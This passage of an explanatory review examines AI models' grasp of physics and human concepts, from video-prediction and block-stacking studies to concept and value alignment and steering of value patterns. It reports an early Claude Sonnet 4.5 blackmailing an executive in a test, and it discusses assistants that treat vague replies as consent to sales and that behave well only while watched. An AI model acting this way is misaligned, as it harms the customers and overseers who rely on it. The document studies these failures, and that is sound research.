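which is 1 when the weights follow the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a network's success depends mainly on whether the target is moving when the video stops, and people's success depends mainly on how many distracting objects there are. With invented weights of (0.8, 0.1) for the network and (0.1, 0.8) for people, the similarity is 0.16 / 0.65, or about 0.25. In the study, the networks' fingerprints had similarities of 0.60 to 0.75 with each other, but only 0.27 to 0.34 with people's.

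A fingerprint shows which clips someone finds hard, so it is only indirect evidence of how they think. Two people who reasoned identically could have different fingerprints if one had poor eyesight. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they use "strategy" as shorthand for a statistical pattern. The networks also differed more than their fingerprints suggest. Any two of them gave the same majority answer on only 72 to 77% of clips, about as often as V-JEPA2 agreed with people (73.6%).

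Some evidence suggests that people and V-JEPA2 differ mainly in how they predict the future. They disagreed on 26.8% of the clips that required a prediction, but on only 10.5% of the clips in which the objects were already touching when the video stopped. However, the second figure represents only four disagreements in about 38 clips.

The study gives good evidence that equal scores don't show equal understanding. Replacing a human observer with V-JEPA2 would give about the same overall accuracy, but more errors about dominoes and fewer about linked objects. Exam scores can mislead in the same way when models can make mistakes that people wouldn't. The study leaves open whether people simulate events in their heads and networks don't.

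### Does practice with blocks help?

Children learn about towers partly by building them and seeing them fall. Theories of grounded cognition suggest that experience supplies what text leaves out. If so, a model might also learn physics better by acting than by reading. In February 2026, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*

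In one task, the model saw a simulated tower whose top block was off-centre and gave a number for how far to move it. It made 16 attempts per image, and a program rewarded each one according to d, the block's remaining distance from the best position:

reward = 20e^(−d²) if the tower was stable, and 2e^(−d²) − 2 if it wasn't.

A perfect move therefore scored 20, while a move that left the tower unstable scored zero or less. Other copies of the model learned either to judge whether a tower was stable or to move a block lying on the floor beside it. For comparison, the researchers trained further copies on examples of correct answers, without trial and error.

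Both methods worked well on the tasks the copies were trained on. Copies trained to move the top block earned nearly all 20 points on new images with either method. In judging stability, copies trained by trial and error reached 94% and those trained on examples reached 97%, so interaction had no advantage.

The skills hardly carried over to related tasks. After learning by trial and error to centre the top block, the model scored slightly below zero when it had to centre a block on the floor, although the two tasks differ mainly in distance. It did better at judging whether a tower was stable, which depends on the same offset. Its accuracy on this task was 0.788 in the paper's table but 0.624 in the text, and guessing would score 0.5. On photographs of real towers, copies trained with either method to judge stability were right about 60% of the time, below the human average.

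Even before any of this training, a probe could easily read a tower's stability from the model. The model may have had this information but failed to express it, as with the overlapping circles. However, a few pixels along the horizontal centre line of these images are enough to show whether the tower is stable, so the probe may have found that pattern rather than a prediction that the tower would fall. Probes can therefore overstate how much physics a model has learned.

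The one sign of deeper learning came from an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It learned to judge stability faster if it had already practised moving the top block, so it must have gained something useful for both tasks.

These results are evidence against the idea that acting and getting feedback is enough to teach general physics. They are weaker evidence about the kind of experience children have, because the model's actions were only numbers and, in the main experiments, it never saw the tower that its move produced. In another version, it saw the results of two earlier moves before making its own, but what it learned didn't carry over even to the single-image version of the same task. A child stacks, drops, throws and chews the same block, while most copies of the model practised only one task and none felt a block's weight.

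V-JEPA2 also casts some doubt on the claim that bodily experience is necessary for understanding everyday physics. It learned from videos without handling objects, and with an add-on trained on labelled clips, it scored within one percentage point of people on Physion. Watching videos may therefore teach a model much of what text leaves out about how objects move. People still did better with dominoes, but the study can't show whether that is because they have handled dominoes themselves.

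## Does understanding human concepts make AI systems safer?

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A good grasp of human concepts looks necessary for this, because people state most of their intentions in those concepts. For example, a parent who tells a household robot to keep a toddler safe for an hour relies on the robot's concept of "safe". If that concept covered only preventing injury, the robot might strap the child into a chair, and it would be following the instruction as it understood it. It's less clear that a good grasp of human concepts is enough for alignment, because a system could interpret an instruction correctly and still not act on it.

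### Concepts before values

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. Young children believe that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. So a child and an adult who both want fair shares may still quarrel over which glass holds more. The researchers worry about similar problems with AI systems that use our words for different things, such as an image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. But agreement on a particular case may not require a shared concept. The adult could also end the quarrel by using two identical glasses, without teaching the child anything about volume.

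An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), makes the argument more exact. It starts from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what that person values. The usual version assumes that the person sees the situation as it really is. If a pedestrian who has never heard of bike lanes stands in one, such a program might conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle.

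The main example is Alice, who wants a coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, which she could reach through an unlocked building, but she assumes the building is locked and goes to the restaurant. An observer who doesn't allow for her mistake will think she prefers fast food.

Suppose the observer watches three trips. On two of them, the bakery is in a courtyard and Alice goes to the restaurant. On the third, there is a bakery that opens onto the street, and she goes there. Suppose also that she does what her tastes and beliefs recommend with a probability of 0.95 (an invented figure). The three trips then have these probabilities:

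| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045 |

An observer who assumes Alice knows about the buildings compares only the first and third rows, and concludes with 95% confidence that she prefers the restaurant. An observer who sees the same trips but starts by treating all four rows as equally likely concludes with about 90% confidence that she prefers the bakery.

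Rane and colleagues simulated this with mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks, some of which had notches that a walker could pass through. One program inferred only which goal a walker preferred, while the other also inferred whether the walker knew about the notches. The two did equally well with walkers who knew about them. But one simulated walker preferred the pink goal, didn't know about the notches, and could reach pink in only one of three mazes. The simpler program inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while the other correctly inferred pink.

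They also give a limit on how much an observer can lose by assuming that the person sees the situation correctly:

loss ≤ γ R D / (1 − γ)².

R is the largest possible reward, D measures how far the person's picture of the situation departs from the real one, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to later rewards. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 90 times R × D, and with γ at 0.99, it is 9,900 times. This is a worst case, so the mistake can be very harmful when the distant future matters, but it may not usually be.

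A hundred people then watched the same routes and judged what each walker preferred. Between 98 and 99% were right in three of the scenarios, and 70% were right in the fourth, where the walker preferred pink but didn't know about the notches. Their judgments correlated at 0.97 with those of the fuller program and at 0.76 with those of the simpler one, but each correlation rests on only four scenarios. The participants had also read in the instructions that some people overlook the notches, and that everyone picks their favourite colour if they think they can reach it. So the experiment shows that most people can use this idea, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

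"Prerequisite" is a strong word for these results, since the simpler program inferred the right preference in three of the four scenarios. It had the concept of a notch, but it failed in the fourth scenario because it treated the walker as having the same information about notches, when the walker had less. The maze therefore tests theory of mind as well as concepts, and a model with a wide explicit-to-applied gap could easily make the same mistake. The better program also had an easy task, because the researchers had given it the only two ways a walker might see the maze. They acknowledge that people can see a real street in countless other ways.

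### Could a model learn values as well as it learns faces?

Some people are more hopeful because models already learn complicated human categories from examples. Grace (2022) makes this argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, in response to the claim that human value is "fragile". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had argued that leaving a single thing out of a description of human values could ruin the future. If the description omitted boredom, for example, a powerful AI might give us the same perfect moment over and over.

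Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks normal. But programs that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. She looked at faces from a website that generates them and found almost nothing wrong, apart from one that she remembers as neon green goo. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a philosopher listing human values from memory might forget boredom. A system that learns from many examples is likely to make smaller mistakes, spread more evenly.

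She then asks how small the mistakes need to be. People's values differ, and one person might reach different conclusions after a month of reflection than after a year. So a range of values could be acceptable, and a future run by an AI whose values fell within that range might be no worse than one run by some other human. She also finds it hard to name a slight error that would be disastrous. For example, she questions whether it would be a catastrophe if an AI cared a little too much about satisfaction and too little about joy.

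The results on social norms partly support her view, since the best models' estimates came close to what Americans think on average. But models understate the differences between societies, so an error that looks small to an American may look large to an Algerian.

Grace's comparison has another weakness. Anyone can see when a face has no nose, so errors in the training examples are rare and easy to correct. People are much worse at recognising a good pension reform or a good upbringing, so the examples from which a model learns our values will contain our mistakes.

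### When the errors matter

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that some small errors are harmless. Let U be the true value of each outcome and V the value that an AI has learned to assign, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. If a is the outcome that is truly best and b is the one the AI picks because V ranks it highest, then

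U(b) ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε.

The AI's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. But the proof requires V to be accurate everywhere, and Jenner and Treutlein worry about a V that is nearly perfect in simple situations, which people understand well, but not in others.

Strong optimisation, meaning a thorough search for whatever scores highest, makes this much more dangerous. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is terrible, but V overrates it so badly that it beats every ordinary plan. An AI that considers n plans at random will come across at least one of these with a probability of

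1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ,

which is 0.1% for 10 plans, about 10% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 100,000. The AI's concept of a good plan is equally accurate in all three cases, but a more powerful search is more likely to find the plans on which it is wrong.

The face generator doesn't have this problem, because it is built to produce typical faces. A closer comparison would be searching all possible images for the one that a face detector rates highest. That image might not look like a face at all. Image classifiers have made similar mistakes, such as labelling a meaningless pattern of bars a crossword puzzle.

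One answer is that an AI needn't choose its actions by such a search. People don't choose friends by searching all possible beings for the one that would most strongly set off their sense of friendliness. Grace imagines a system that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as what to do in the hallway, without looking for strange new ways to make the house tidy. She thinks customers may prefer systems like this, because people often prefer an employee who does the job predictably to one with surprising ideas.

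Jenner and Treutlein reply that this depends on how hard the job is. Driving someone across town requires no new ideas, but a system that reliably did something humanity has never managed, such as preventing every disease, would have to find methods nobody had thought of. If they are right, concepts that work well in ordinary use are reassuring in a system that does ordinary work, but much less reassuring in one built to do things humans can't.

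Unfamiliar situations can cause trouble even without a powerful search. For example, people who agree about privacy, grief and consent in every familiar case may disagree about whether a company should be allowed to use a recording of a dead man's voice to wish his widow a happy birthday. A model that matched their past judgments perfectly could still extend these concepts in a way none of them would accept.

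### Knowing without caring

In the cases so far, the AI tries to do what people value but misjudges what that is. An AI could also judge correctly and still do something else. "Motivation" here means whatever in a system determines which outcomes it works towards, and implies nothing about feelings.

In the blog post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a superhuman AI with no concern for people would destroy them, for instance to use their resources. A reader asked in the comments why today's language models, which seem to care about people, aren't evidence against his wider pessimism. Someone, apparently Soares himself, replied that models do show some understanding of human values, but that the worry had always been that an AI "knows but doesn't care", meaning that it could understand what people value without caring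 about it.

The reader replied that this describes a model that only predicts text. Developers train chatbots further to prefer some answers to others, which gives them something like values. Because a model already understands human language by then, it is less likely to misunderstand what this training rewards. If rewarded for funny jokes, a model that doesn't understand humour might just repeat a few popular ones, while one that does would be more likely to stay funny with new audiences.

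The response was that a model learns many concepts close to the intended one, such as what people *think* they want, or what their choices suggest they want. These concepts usually lead to the same answer, so training may attach the model's motivation to the wrong concept. Similarly, evolution selected monkeys for passing on their genes, and they do this fairly well without having the concept of genetic fitness. The reader objected that monkeys couldn't have understood that concept, whereas a language model can understand human values.

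Humans are a better test of this objection than monkeys, because we understand genetic fitness and still use contraception. Understanding what evolution selected us for hasn't made us want it. But the order of events may matter, since our desires evolved long before anyone had the concept of genetic fitness, whereas developers shape a chatbot's preferences after it has learned what people value. The reader's optimism is therefore reasonable, but it is a claim about how training works, so a model's high score on a test of norms or emotions can't confirm it.

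Some evidence suggests that behaviour can change while understanding stays the same. The early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that sometimes blackmailed an executive could almost certainly have explained why blackmail is wrong. Strengthening its pattern for calm made blackmail less common, but is very unlikely to have taught the model anything new about right and wrong. The scenario was artificial, so the result doesn't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

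Better understanding can also make a system with bad goals more dangerous. The skill that let GPT-5 give characters false beliefs in a game would be as useful for committing fraud as for writing novels.

### Do abstract values reach decisions?

If a model's concept of equality had no connection with its choices, teaching it more about equality wouldn't make it fairer. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this connection inside six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. It used ten values, including equality, integrity, curiosity, courage and rest.

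For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 that had nothing to do with it. A language model expanded each sentence into a short explanation, and GPT-4o rated every word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it called the value to mind. The researchers then trained a probe on 720 of the 800 explanations. For a list of numbers x inside the model, the probe computes

score = max(0, w · x + b),

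where training sets w and b so that the score matches GPT-4o's rating. The probes worked best in the middle layers of most of the models.

The probes had learned only from abstract statements, so the researchers tested whether they also responded to concrete events. In one story, children spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic. The word "curiosity" doesn't appear, but a model that connects the concept with such behaviour should show the pattern for it. In all six models, the probe for each value scored stories about that value higher than stories about the other values. The probes' scores also agreed closely with relevance ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probes passed a similar test on texts about decisions. But to produce those texts, the researchers had told the models to analyse a story "only from the perspective of human-value", so the probes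 may have responded to explicit discussion of values rather than to values that guided a choice.

The second experiment is better evidence about decisions, because it changed the models' internal activity. The researchers added a positive multiple of w to x to strengthen a value, or a negative multiple to suppress it, and gave each model up to 200 test items. In one, a student's friend from a rival country wants to talk about the conflict between their nations. Llama 3 8B normally chose to discuss it openly, but when the researchers strengthened the pattern for patriotism, it chose to steer the conversation towards common interests and its own country's good points. Across the models, strengthening a value made them more likely to choose the option that expressed it and to say that a story was related to it.

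The same changes had no clear effect on the abstract statements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors in a model. A simpler explanation is that almost all the abstract statements were clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, so a small change could hardly affect the answers. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues had removed the stories and choices on which a model was already nearly certain, which left cases where its average answer was around 50%. Repeating the test with ambiguous abstract statements could help distinguish the two explanations.

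Strengthening a value's pattern didn't always improve the model's judgment, either. In one story, a scientist persists with an unpopular theory out of ego, "not by courage". Qwen3-8B at first answered that the story wasn't related to courage. With the pattern strengthened, it answered that the story was related, because the story mentions courage. In another story, a man frames a map to a hidden city instead of following it, and the model with the strengthened pattern treated this as a sign of curiosity. Strengthening the pattern seems to make a model find the value everywhere, including where it doesn't apply.

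The study shows that small models have patterns for abstract values that respond to concrete events and can affect the models' choices when researchers manipulate them. It had no human baseline, and GPT-4o supplied the labels and many of the stories. It also leaves open whether these values motivate the models, because the researchers chose which value to strengthen in the main test of decisions. Someone who wanted a less honest model could use the same method to suppress integrity.

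### Telling misunderstanding from indifference

Suppose a company's AI sales assistant renews subscriptions for customers who said only "Sounds good, let me think about it". The assistant may have a poor concept of consent, or its training to make sales may outweigh a good one. Better examples of consent would help in the first case but not much in the second. Asking the assistant to define consent wouldn't show which case applies, since it would probably answer well in both.

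Alice's third trip suggests a better test. When the bakery opened onto the street, her ignorance of the buildings no longer affected her choice, so the choice revealed what she liked. With the assistant, researchers could keep the customers' words the same and vary what the assistant stands to gain. In half of the cases, treating a vague reply as consent would bring in a sale. In the other half, it would commit the company to a refund. These are invented results for two assistants:

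| | Treats a vague reply as consent to a sale | Treats a vague reply as consent to a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Poor concept of consent | 40% | 40% |
| Good concept, outweighed by sales | 40% | 5% |

The first assistant makes the same mistake whether or not it helps sales, as we would expect from a misunderstanding. The second can evidently tell a vague reply from an agreement, because it does so when a mistake would cost money.

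Researchers could also add a neutral note to the customer's file saying that she hasn't decided yet. If the renewals then stopped, the assistant had probably missed this earlier or failed to use what it knew, as models often did in the story about the mouldy crisps. If the renewals continued, the assistant's motivation would be the more likely cause. The note would have to look like an ordinary part of the file, because an assistant that took it for a warning might behave well only while it expected someone to check.

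A third possibility is that the goal distorts how the assistant applies the concept, just as a salesperson who badly wants a sale may sincerely hear agreement in a polite brush-off. The assistant's answers would then look just like those in the second row of the table. A probe for consent, trained on conversations where nothing is at stake, might show whether the goal changed the assistant's judgment or only its actions. If the probe indicated "no consent" while the assistant renewed the subscription anyway, the assistant probably had the right judgment and didn't act on it. If it indicated "no consent" for the refunds but "consent" for the same words when the assistant could make a sale, the goal had probably changed the judgment itself.
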